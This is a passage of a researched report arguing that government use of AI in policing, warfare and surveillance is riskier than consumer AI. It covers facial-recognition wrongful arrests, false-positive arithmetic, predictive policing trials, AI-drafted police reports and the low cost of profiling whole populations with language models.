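# Government use of AI in policing, war and intelligence: the case that it is riskier than consumer AI, and proposals to pause it

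## What the claim is and which government uses it covers

Police forces, armies, border agencies and intelligence services now use artificial intelligence in much of their work. Software compares a face on a camera with a database of photographs, ranks travellers by risk, searches intercepted messages and proposes targets for artillery. Most public argument about the dangers of AI concerns chatbots, companion apps and the companies that sell them. Critics, many of whom agree on little else, think government use should get more attention than consumer AI. They argue that the same technology is more dangerous when a state uses it, because a state can watch, arrest, deport and kill, and the people affected never agreed to have it used on them.

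The debate has produced three main policy options. Suspension would temporarily stop government use of a system or class of systems and set conditions for resuming it. Licensing would require developers to get official permission to train, release or sell certain models. Under public ownership, a government would hold part or all of an AI company. Licensing and public ownership could increase the government power that worries the critics, so it matters exactly what they claim.

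### The claim, and two others that resemble it

The claim is that AI used in coercive functions has more potential for harm than consumer AI of equal technical quality. A coercive function is government work that can result in force, detention, deportation, surveillance or a compulsory penalty. Consumer AI means products that people choose to use, mainly chatbots and AI companions.

The claim compares government and consumer systems of equal quality, so it concerns what happens after a system makes a mistake. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly flags one in every thousand people who are not being sought, a share called its false-positive rate. In a photo-album app, the mistake puts the wrong name under a holiday picture. If a police force runs the same program on a crowd of 100,000 people, none of them wanted for anything, it gets about 100 false suspects.

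The worry covers harmful uses of AI that works as intended, as well as mistakes. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and supports most military uses of it. But Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused two uses. He argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. More accurate models would ease the concern about weapons but make the concern about surveillance more serious.

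The word "potential" also limits the claim to harm that a use of the technology can cause, rather than harm already done. A chatbot with an enormous number of users could cause more total harm than a police database, even if the worst harm the police can do with the database is far greater.

Someone can accept this claim without wanting to pause AI development, though people often confuse the two positions. They might, for example, want the police to use fewer models and companies to build more. Clyde Wayne Crews, one of the claim's most persistent advocates, thinks the federal government generally should not regulate AI at all.

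The claim leaves out routine government uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, lets agencies report their most routine uses collectively. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists twenty of these, including scheduling meetings, sorting email, drafting documents and booking travel. The last item is unlocking a phone by facial recognition, which is closely related to the technique that can pick a suspect out of a crowd. Whether a use is coercive depends on what the software does for the state, not on the technique alone.

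The claim covers only some uses of AI in benefit offices. It includes a fraud score that triggers a compulsory repayment, but not translating a leaflet or rewriting a benefit letter in plain language. *Do Less, Government*, by a technologist who writes under the pseudonym officialmscott, describes an agency drifting from one kind of use to the other, first using a tool to draft letters, then to score cases, and then to deny claims automatically. Some uses near the line are meant to protect people. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a guidance page on the EU's AI law, classes as high-risk the systems that police use to estimate how much danger a person faces from domestic violence. A wrong estimate can leave a victim without protection, which is a serious harm of a different kind from a wrongful arrest.

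### Five steps from data to correction

Harm of this kind usually needs a sequence of events, and it helps to separate them:

1. An agency collects data, by recording it, demanding it or buying it.
2. Software selects a person or a target from that data.
3. Someone decides what to do. Where software ranks, flags or recommends while a person formally decides, it is decision support. The known weakness of the arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.
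4. The state applies force or a penalty: an arrest, a deportation order, a missile. An autonomous weapon, which once activated selects and attacks targets without further human action, folds selection, decision and force into one.
5. Somebody notices an error, or fails to, and the state corrects it if it still can.

Every step after the first is also a chance to stop the mistake. A false match does little damage if a detective checks the alibi before making an arrest. So the claim is partly empirical. A state with a mediocre tool may do less harm than its critics fear if the checks at the third and fifth steps work well, but even a very good tool can ruin somebody's life if officials accept its output without checking it.

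### Why a state might be different

Critics usually give some mix of several reasons. The first is that people cannot opt out. As officialmscott observes, a customer harmed by a bank's AI can change banks and sue, while a person wrongly flagged by a benefits office must accept the error or hire a lawyer. The second is that governments have a monopoly on legal force, which no chatbot company has. The third is secrecy, since outsiders cannot contest a system they do not know about. The Department of Justice (2025), for instance, acknowledged withholding some details of its AI uses as sensitive to law enforcement. The fourth is legal immunity, which shields governments and officials from many of the lawsuits that a company would face.

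The fifth reason is that AI leaves fewer people who can refuse. Fortune (2026) reported on a case study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best recent American unit with 2,000 fewer service members. There are far fewer human operators, although they still make the crucial decisions, according to Helen Toner, who oversees the research centre that published the study.

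European lawmakers accepted part of this reasoning. In *Recital 59* of the EU AI Act, they justified special treatment of police AI by citing a "significant degree of power imbalance" and the possibility of surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty.

Four of the five reasons, though, are about the state and would apply just as well if it kept its records on paper. Governments had secrecy, immunity and a monopoly on force long before they had machine learning. If AI changes anything, it does so by making these powers cheaper to use and replacing the people whose labour they required. Crews bases his argument on the first change, specifically the falling cost of monitoring and classifying people.

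States also have duties that most sellers of chatbots do not. A US agency must test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer a way to appeal, according to the law firm Wiley's summary of the federal rules, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025). These rules do not apply to national security systems. A clause that places military or intelligence uses outside an AI law or rule is called a national-security exemption, and it removes the duties from some of the uses where the stakes are highest.

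### Who holds the view

The fullest statement of the claim comes from the free-market right, in Crews's two-part essay *Misalignment by design* (September 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, employs Crews and published the essay. Crews argues that the greater hazard is "government using AI to do more things to us". AI lowers the cost of collecting information, watching people and predicting what they will do. Crews thinks those abilities can be liberating in voluntary dealings between private parties. But a government that could never before afford to monitor millions of people now can, and will face great pressure to do it.

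Crews had already argued in 2024, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *This model AI legislation would regulate government instead of the private sector*, that government misuse is arguably more urgent than private misuse because private firms face liability and lawsuits. But Crews objects to much more than coercion, including research subsidies, political control of data centres and an expanded welfare state. A reader can accept everything Crews writes about surveillance without opposing the welfare state.

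Finn Andreen reaches a similar conclusion from political theory in *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, an August 2025 essay for Mises Wire, published by the libertarian Mises Institute. Andreen complains that scientists who warn about AI falling into the hands of "bad actors" never count the state among them. The essay relies on the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force. Andreen says AI can help citizens as well as governments, since citizens can use it to read legislation and check public spending.

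Civil-liberties groups, most of which would reject the rest of that politics, make the comparison in nearly the same terms. In Amnesty International's *Civil society calls on the EU to draw limits on surveillance technology*, they argue that the imbalance between authorities and the people they watch is "even more profound" when AI enters policing, security and migration control, and that this raises the risk of harm. They also argue that police AI does the most harm to communities that are already marginalised, a point Crews and Andreen leave out.

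Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer advocacy group, takes a similar but distinct position. In *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, it and some thirty other organisations asked the government not to use Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They added that until Congress passes robust legislation, "no LLM, including Grok, should be trusted" for federal use. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) Their complaint is mostly about bias and unreliability, and it would apply to a tool that drafts memos as well as one that picks people for deportation.

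The agreement across party lines is real but limited. It is strongest on surveillance, where Crews, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, wants a ban on AI in warrantless sweeps. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the arguments rest on the nature of the state, and people who distrust the state for opposite reasons can all make them without counting injuries.

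### The case that governments are too slow

The most careful argument on the other side is *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. Forethought argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI. Private job listings, for example, are four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. As a result, Forethought expects officials to lack the tools to handle crises caused by AI and to depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee. It also expects agencies to automate in a hurry after some conspicuous failure, with less time for testing and more powerful systems than if they had started earlier.

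This last point is a problem for anyone who favours a broad suspension, since a long stop could produce that rush. It is less of a problem for the claim itself, because an organisation can consistently want more AI in the standards agency and less in the deportation service. Forethought pays most attention to the civilian side of government, which it describes as especially slow, and it also lists dangers, including automated military processes that escalate a conflict and officials who exploit their control of government systems.

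The right is divided too. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, call the government "dangerously behind on AI" in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. They mean mainly that it lacked the staff to foresee trends such as rising energy demand.

The US military has taken the argument for speed much further. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered its forces to become "AI-first". Pete Hegseth, its secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but the memorandum contains no estimate of either risk. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its users intend. Hegseth wants the newest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time)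 in service within 30 days of their public release. He also wants them free of any usage policy (a developer's terms on what customers may do with its model) that would limit lawful military applications. The memorandum names projects that run from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", so Hegseth is arguing for speed in the same functions that the critics have in mind.

### How much AI the US government uses

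Two public records give some idea of the scale, and each has a large hole in it.

Civilian agencies file an inventory of their AI "use cases" every year. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, up 105% from 2024 according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%. The percentages differ because Government Executive counted 1,757 entries for 2024, while the Brookings figures imply about 2,130. Neither is a good measure of growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

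Brookings counts 170 law enforcement entries at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security, together about 7% of the whole list. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found that law enforcement is the largest category at Homeland Security. The immigration enforcement agency ICE nearly doubled its total in a year, to 51. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the FBI went from 19 uses to 50. These counts are a poor guide to how many people the systems affect, because an entry can be a nationwide search tool or a small trial in one office.

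Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on rights, safety or access to services. The label is a poor guide to coercion, since almost half of these uses are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where examples include summaries of clinical data. Between 2024 and 2025, 32 uses lost their earlier high-risk label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". Decision support by definition leaves the formal decision to a person, so an agency can nearly always say that the AI was not the principal basis. Of the high-impact uses already deployed, more than 85% lacked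 some of the safeguard information that OMB requires.

The inventory does not include the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. For the military, one has to look at contracts. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) collects federal contracts whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence.

| Contracts dated | Money committed, all agencies | Potential value, all agencies | Defense share of potential value |
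|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

The last figure, potential value, needs some care because it is what the government could spend under the contracts. It is more than twelve times what the government had committed, and much of it is in agreements that set a price only when an order is placed. The three periods also differ in length. Still, committed money grew more than tenfold from the second period to the third, and all other agencies combined account for about one dollar in ninety of potential value.

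Some of the military's share is for non-coercive work. One project in Hegseth's memorandum would give AI models to all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel, many of whom will presumably use them to write emails. The contract data do not separate such uses from targeting. Private investment is also much larger than public spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone.

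## How a software match leads to an arrest

Police use facial recognition in two ways. In a database search, a detective compares a picture of an unknown suspect with millions of stored photographs. In live recognition, software compares passers-by filmed by a street camera with a watch-list of people the police want to find. Almost all the known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States began with a database search, where a mistake can go unquestioned for months. A live alert at least brings an officer to the person within minutes.

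### From a photograph to a warrant

*Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida for a crab fisherman whom police arrested after a false match, describes how a database search works. An operator uploads a picture of the suspect, called the probe image. Software finds the face in it and converts the features into a string of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with those in the database, gives each a similarity score and returns a list of candidates, which may contain dozens or hundreds of faces. A human reviewer picks one, and a detective shows that person's photograph to a witness, applies for a warrant, or does both.

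Problems can start with the probe image. Database photographs are mostly mugshots and driving-licence pictures, taken from the front in good light. The probe often comes from a ceiling camera, with the face turned away or half in shadow, and the software makes a poor template from such an image.

A 93% match score measures only how close two templates are, though it is easily misread as a 93% chance of having the right person. The chance that the candidate is the culprit also depends on how many other people would score as highly and on whether the culprit is in the database. If the culprit isn't, every name the search returns is wrong. Suppose that one photograph in a million shows a stranger who could pass for the suspect. FACES, the Florida database in the Dillon case, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so a search would turn up about 38 lookalikes.

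A judge deciding on a warrant may know none of this. In a Cleveland murder case, the ACLU of Ohio says, the search produced "multiple photos of multiple people". Police focused on one man, Qeyeon Tolbert, and got a warrant to search his home without telling the judge that they had used facial recognition. That omission put the murder prosecution at risk. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the home, comparing the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed.

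The fact that a name came from facial recognition can also get lost as people pass it on. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition, but told two others only that someone had "recognized" Williams, who spent six months in jail.

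The worst failure comes when police try to confirm the match with a line-up. The software has searched millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's. Police then place the photograph of this candidate among "fillers", people who resemble the candidate. Even an innocent candidate is likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, so an honest witness with a fairly good memory will pick the candidate. The detective appears to have two pieces of evidence, but the second mostly repeats the first. More than half of the wrongful arrests in the ACLU of Florida's count involved such a line-up. An officer who compares the candidate's photograph with the culprit's by eye has the same problem, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance.

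Many departments already tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule, but according to the complaint it did not say how officers should corroborate a lead. Detroit and Indiana have a better rule, which forbids an arrest based only on a match and a photo line-up. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling may do little for people like Dillon, because a detective can cite a tainted line-up as corroboration.

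### Dillon and Lipps

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. According to the complaint, an officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. A sergeant in the neighbouring sheriff's office apparently ran those photographs through FACES and reported that Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features".

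The detective phoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. The detective also checked licence-plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, which was unlikely to describe Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. But the manager picked Dillon from six photographs and was "100%" sure. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. According to the complaint, the warrant application left out the phone call, the plate search, the "regular customer" remark and the quality of the image. A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

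These are one side's allegations. Biometric Update reported that the police say two witnesses picked Dillon out, and Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would throw anyone out of his office who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, lost far more time. In spring 2025 someone used a photo ID to defraud banks in Fargo, North Dakota. *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (Janos, 2026) reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the ID picture through Clearview AI, a search engine built on billions of photographs, many taken from the internet, and that it flagged Lipps. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota and that her bank records put her in Tennessee at the time.

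US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025. According to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), she reached a Fargo jail on 30 October. Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, said his department did not learn that she was in custody until 5 December. Her lawyer raised the new evidence a week later, and a detective interviewed her on 19 December. She was freed on 23 December, more than five months after her arrest but less than three weeks after Zibolski said his department learned she was in custody.

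Zibolski defended the process, pointing out that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had issued the warrant and authorised extradition. But a review of the police file can miss errors in the file itself. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that he also admitted "investigative errors" and said officers should not have used the tool. The city denies Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her suit.

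Both cases involved bad detective work, and police were arresting the wrong people on the word of eyewitnesses long before they had computers. But a careless detective used to need some link between a suspect and a crime. A database search removes that requirement, so a grandmother in Tennessee now depends on detectives in North Dakota to be careful.

### How many people

In January 2025, the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* recorded at least eight known cases of wrongful arrest. Yu and Wessler listed fourteen in April 2026, and the Dillon complaint counted fifteen that June. The fifteenth case was Jalil Richardson's. Jacksonville's sheriff's office had brought him from North Carolina and held him for nearly three months. Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky case, is not on the ACLU's lists, so the count is at least sixteen. The Federation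 of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure of nine as of March 2026.

The increase does not mean that errors are becoming more common, since cases can take years to become public. Maryland's case against Kimberlee Williams, which dates from 2021, took nearly five. The error rate is also unknown. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, so the sixteen known arrests would be a tiny share of all the searches in the country. But sixteen is a minimum, because people can only complain of a false match if they know there was one, and police have repeatedly failed to mention the match.

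### The arithmetic of rare targets

Live recognition has a different difficulty because hardly anyone in a crowd is wanted. Suppose 20 people in a crowd of 100,000 are on a watch-list, and the system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 6,000 of the others. It would correctly flag 18 people and wrongly flag about 17 (99,980 ÷ 6,000). Only about half the alerts would be right, even though the system wrongly flags very few of the people it scans.

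The result depends heavily on how many wanted people there are:

| Wanted people in the crowd of 100,000 (hypothetical) | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 17 | 92% |
| 20 | 18 | 17 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 17 | 10% |

The one-in-6,000 rate is realistic for an older setting of the software. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured it for Britain's National Physical Laboratory by testing the software that London's Metropolitan Police uses with a watch-list of 10,000 faces. The system detected 89% of the people it was looking for. The force has since used a stricter threshold, and in street use it reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or about one in 250,000. At that rate, the hypothetical crowd would produce 18 correct alerts and probably no false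 ones. But a stricter threshold also lets more wanted people walk past undetected, and the force has no way to count them.

Even when a facial recognition system has a very low false-positive rate, every alert it produces is false if no wanted person passes the cameras. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but this is a simple count.

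The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the standard tests of database searches. In 2018, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka at NIST found that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, and later algorithms have done better. Those tests mostly used good photographs of people who were in the database, so they are little help in predicting how the software will handle a shadowy picture of someone who isn't.

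Errors are also more common for some groups than others. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a 2019 test of 189 algorithms by the same NIST team, found that false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, though some algorithms showed little difference. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software that British police use to search their national database. At a low threshold, the software produced false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women). The Home Office said it had bought a replacement.

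London's live deployments wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten is too few to measure a rate, and a fair comparison would need to account for who walked past the cameras. The American arrests show a similar pattern. Biometric Update reported that all but one of the ten cases public by August 2025 involved a Black person, although several later cases involved white people.

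### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers have a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on their phones. Joseph Cox of the technology outlet 404 Media revealed it in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People, Leaked Emails Show* (2025). When an officer points the phone at someone's face, the app searches government photographs, including those border officials take of travellers, and returns a name and immigration details. *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App, DHS Document Says* (2025), a later 404 Media report, described an internal document under which people cannot decline a scan and the government keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

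With the app, one officer can take the photo, review the match and make the arrest within a few minutes on the street, so much depends on how far that officer trusts the result. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that immigration officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of status, which could override even a birth certificate. If officers follow that, they have less room to doubt the software than the Fargo police had. The app can be wrong. In January 2026, for example, 404 Media reported that two scans of the same detained woman had returned two different names. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that month that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. The government has not published an error rate for these street scans.

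London's Metropolitan Police is trying something similar on a smaller scale. It has begun a pilot that gives 100 officers phone-based facial recognition, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026).

### What the police get from facial recognition

The best evidence for the police comes from London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspects in rape and domestic abuse cases. Nobody was arrested because of a false alert that year. By the time of its court victory, the force had made more than 2,100 such arrests in all. A force that stops a handful of people by mistake and arrests hundreds of wanted ones has a strong case on accuracy, but that does not address the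 objections of people who don't want their faces scanned at all.

In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts and buildings for six months and made 173 arrests in 24 operations. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. That comparison doesn't control for anything else that changed in Croydon. Some of the 173 people would have ended up in custody anyway, perhaps after committing another offence.

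Police also use facial recognition to find victims. In 2018 Delhi's police compared photographs of about 45,000 children in care homes with pictures of missing children and reported 2,930 matches in four days. That figure should be treated with caution, because an Indian ministry told a court the following year that the system's accuracy was below 1% and that it could not tell boys from girls. A three-week American operation in 2023 is a more convincing example. Homeland Security Investigations used facial recognition and other tools on old images of child abuse and reported 311 probable identifications of unknown victims. A false match is less dangerous in a search for victims than in a search for suspects, provided that investigators check it before they contact a family.

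Only a few studies look at crime across many places. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared cities that had adopted the technology with cities that had not yet done so, using data from 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. Violent crime and homicide fell after adoption, with no sign of wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), by an overlapping team, had found that adoption went with a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates. The two studies measure different arrests, so both could be right. But cities that buy facial recognition probably buy other things too, and neither study can rule out that those purchases explain its results, so the benefit to crime rates is plausible but unproven.

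### Forecasting crimes and criminals

Facial recognition starts with a past crime, whereas predictive policing forecasts where and when crimes will occur, or who will commit them or become a victim. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition from a British civil-liberties group, calls these predictive systems discriminatory. The usual argument is that they learn from police records, which depend on where officers have looked for crime. If a forecast leads police to send more patrols to a district, they record more offences there, and the next forecast rates the district as even riskier.

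Evaluations of software that predicts where crime will happen are mixed. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler and colleagues randomly chose whether Los Angeles patrols would use a map from an algorithm or from a police analyst each day. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst did, and patrols using its maps cut crime by about 7%. Several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm. In *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2021), Ratcliffe and colleagues, who were independent of the software's vendor, randomly assigned police districts to different kinds of patrol. Where marked cars patrolled the map squares that the software had picked, property crime fell by 31%. But those squares had so little crime that the drop was not statistically significant, and the team doubted that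 it would affect the city's overall crime. Unmarked cars made no meaningful difference.

PredPol did badly elsewhere. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023) checked 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, against later crime reports, and fewer than 100 matched. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the software, so few of the misses were probably crimes that police had prevented by acting on a forecast. The company, by then called Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023.

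Forecasts about individuals have the weaker record. Chicago kept a list of people scored by their risk of involvement in a shooting. *Predictions Put into Practice*, a RAND Corporation study by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), compared the 426 people on an early version of the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had little guidance on how to help the people listed, and the researchers suspected that police were using the list to find suspects. Chicago abandoned the programme in 2019.

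The practice continued despite this. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used some form of predictive policing. There are still few published trials, and no good evidence that forecasts about individuals prevent violence.

### Reports written by AI

The newest of these tools, such as Axon's Draft One and Mark43's ReportAI, turn body-camera recordings into a draft police report for an officer to edit. Every later step depends on that report. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments across the United States adopting this kind of software.

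The software's main selling point is that it saves time, but the best early test found no saving. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports at a police department in New Hampshire. Officers who had the software took as long to write their reports as those who did not. Newer models may do better.

Prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers treat a police report as an officer's own memory, which is dangerous when AI wrote the draft. A police department in Utah found a draft stating that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. That error is obvious, but an officer editing a draft at the end of a shift could easily miss a plausible one, such as a sentence attributed to the wrong person, and may later remember the draft better than the event. Since January 2026, California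 has required police to disclose when AI wrote a report and to keep the first draft, so that defence lawyers can see what the officer changed.

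## How separate records become a file on each person

Mass analysis of records looks for suspects among everybody, whereas a facial recognition search starts with a picture of a suspect. Most of the records are routine, such as a phone's location, an airline booking, a card payment or a public post, and few reveal much until somebody combines them.

In the early 1970s, a US federal committee warned that an agency could combine pieces of data from different records into a "dossier" on a person, as Salvaggio (2025) recounts in *The AI State is a Surveillance State*. The committee thought nobody yet had the technical means to do this widely. Its principles shaped the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how federal agencies share personal data.

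### From scattered records to a ranked list

Suppose an agency buys a dataset of phone locations. It contains no names, only a number for each phone, but one phone is at a particular house at night and a particular hospital on weekdays. A property register names the owner of the house, and the hospital's website lists a nurse with the same name. The agency now knows whose phone it is and where that person has been. It can search travel, financial and social-media records for the nurse's name, email address or phone number, and add whatever it finds to a file on the nurse.

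A language model can then summarise the file in a page. If the agency does this for a whole population, it can ask the model to score each file on a given question and send the highest-scoring files to an official.

Software could link some of a person's records before language models existed. ICE, for example, has used FALCON-SA, a tool made by the data company Palantir, to link people across government and commercial databases. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), an article in the online law journal Just Security, explains that older tools mostly needed a shared identifier, such as a phone number, and data that analysts had already sorted into categories. Language models can work directly from reports, transcripts and posts, and can sometimes identify a writer from style and subject matter alone. In recent studies, they matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified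 some of the people in a set of anonymised interviews. Analysts can also ask them open-ended questions, such as who is likely to join a protest against ICE or organise an anti-abortion rally.

A mistake made early in the process is hard to spot later. For example, if a nurse rents a house from an owner with the same surname, the file may mix the two people's debts and opinions, and the summary will read as smoothly as an accurate one.

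### Why labour used to be the limit

Until recently, people had to read the files. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At that ratio of one agent for every 67 files, keeping files on 330 million people would take about five million agents. East Germany came closer to watching everyone, but besides its full-time secret police it needed one per cent of the population as informants, according to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity.

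A rough calculation shows how far the cost of reading has fallen. Suppose each of 330 million people has a file of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is about 7,500 words, or half an hour's reading. Reading every file once would take analysts 165 million hours, or 82,500 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. At $100,000 per analyst per year, this would cost $8.25 billion.

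A model would have to read 3.3 trillion tokens:

| Price per million tokens read | Cost of reading every file once |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | $330,000 |
| $1 | $3.3 million |
| $5 | $16.5 million |

The lowest and highest prices in the table are late-2025 prices for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Companies charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. At Opus's price of $25 per million tokens written, a 500-token summary of each person would add about $4 million. That brings the total to roughly $21 million, a quarter of one per cent of the cost of the analysts. If prices rose tenfold, it would still be only 2.5 per cent.

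This calculation leaves out the work of obtaining the data, linking it correctly and running the model on secure computers, and a detailed location history could be many times longer than 10,000 tokens. It also leaves out the investigations that follow. If the model flags one person in a thousand, the agency has 330,000 people to look into, which would take 6,600 analyst-years at a week each. Labour therefore still limits how many people a state can investigate, though it no longer limits how many it can profile. That limit disappears too if the penalty needs no investigation, as when an official cancels a visa based on a summary.

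### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The US Supreme Court has made it harder for the government to demand location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required the government to get a warrant before making a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's past locations. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 in June 2026, it held that police had carried out a search when they got a user's location data from Google, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

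Federal agencies argue that the warrant rule covers only data they compel a company to produce, so they can buy similar data from brokers without one. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democratic critic of the practice, said in a Senate speech that FBI director Kash Patel had confirmed in 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data (*Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms*, 2026). Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command also bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several military branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day.

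The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate did not take it up, and similar legislation was still pending in July 2026.

### Section 702

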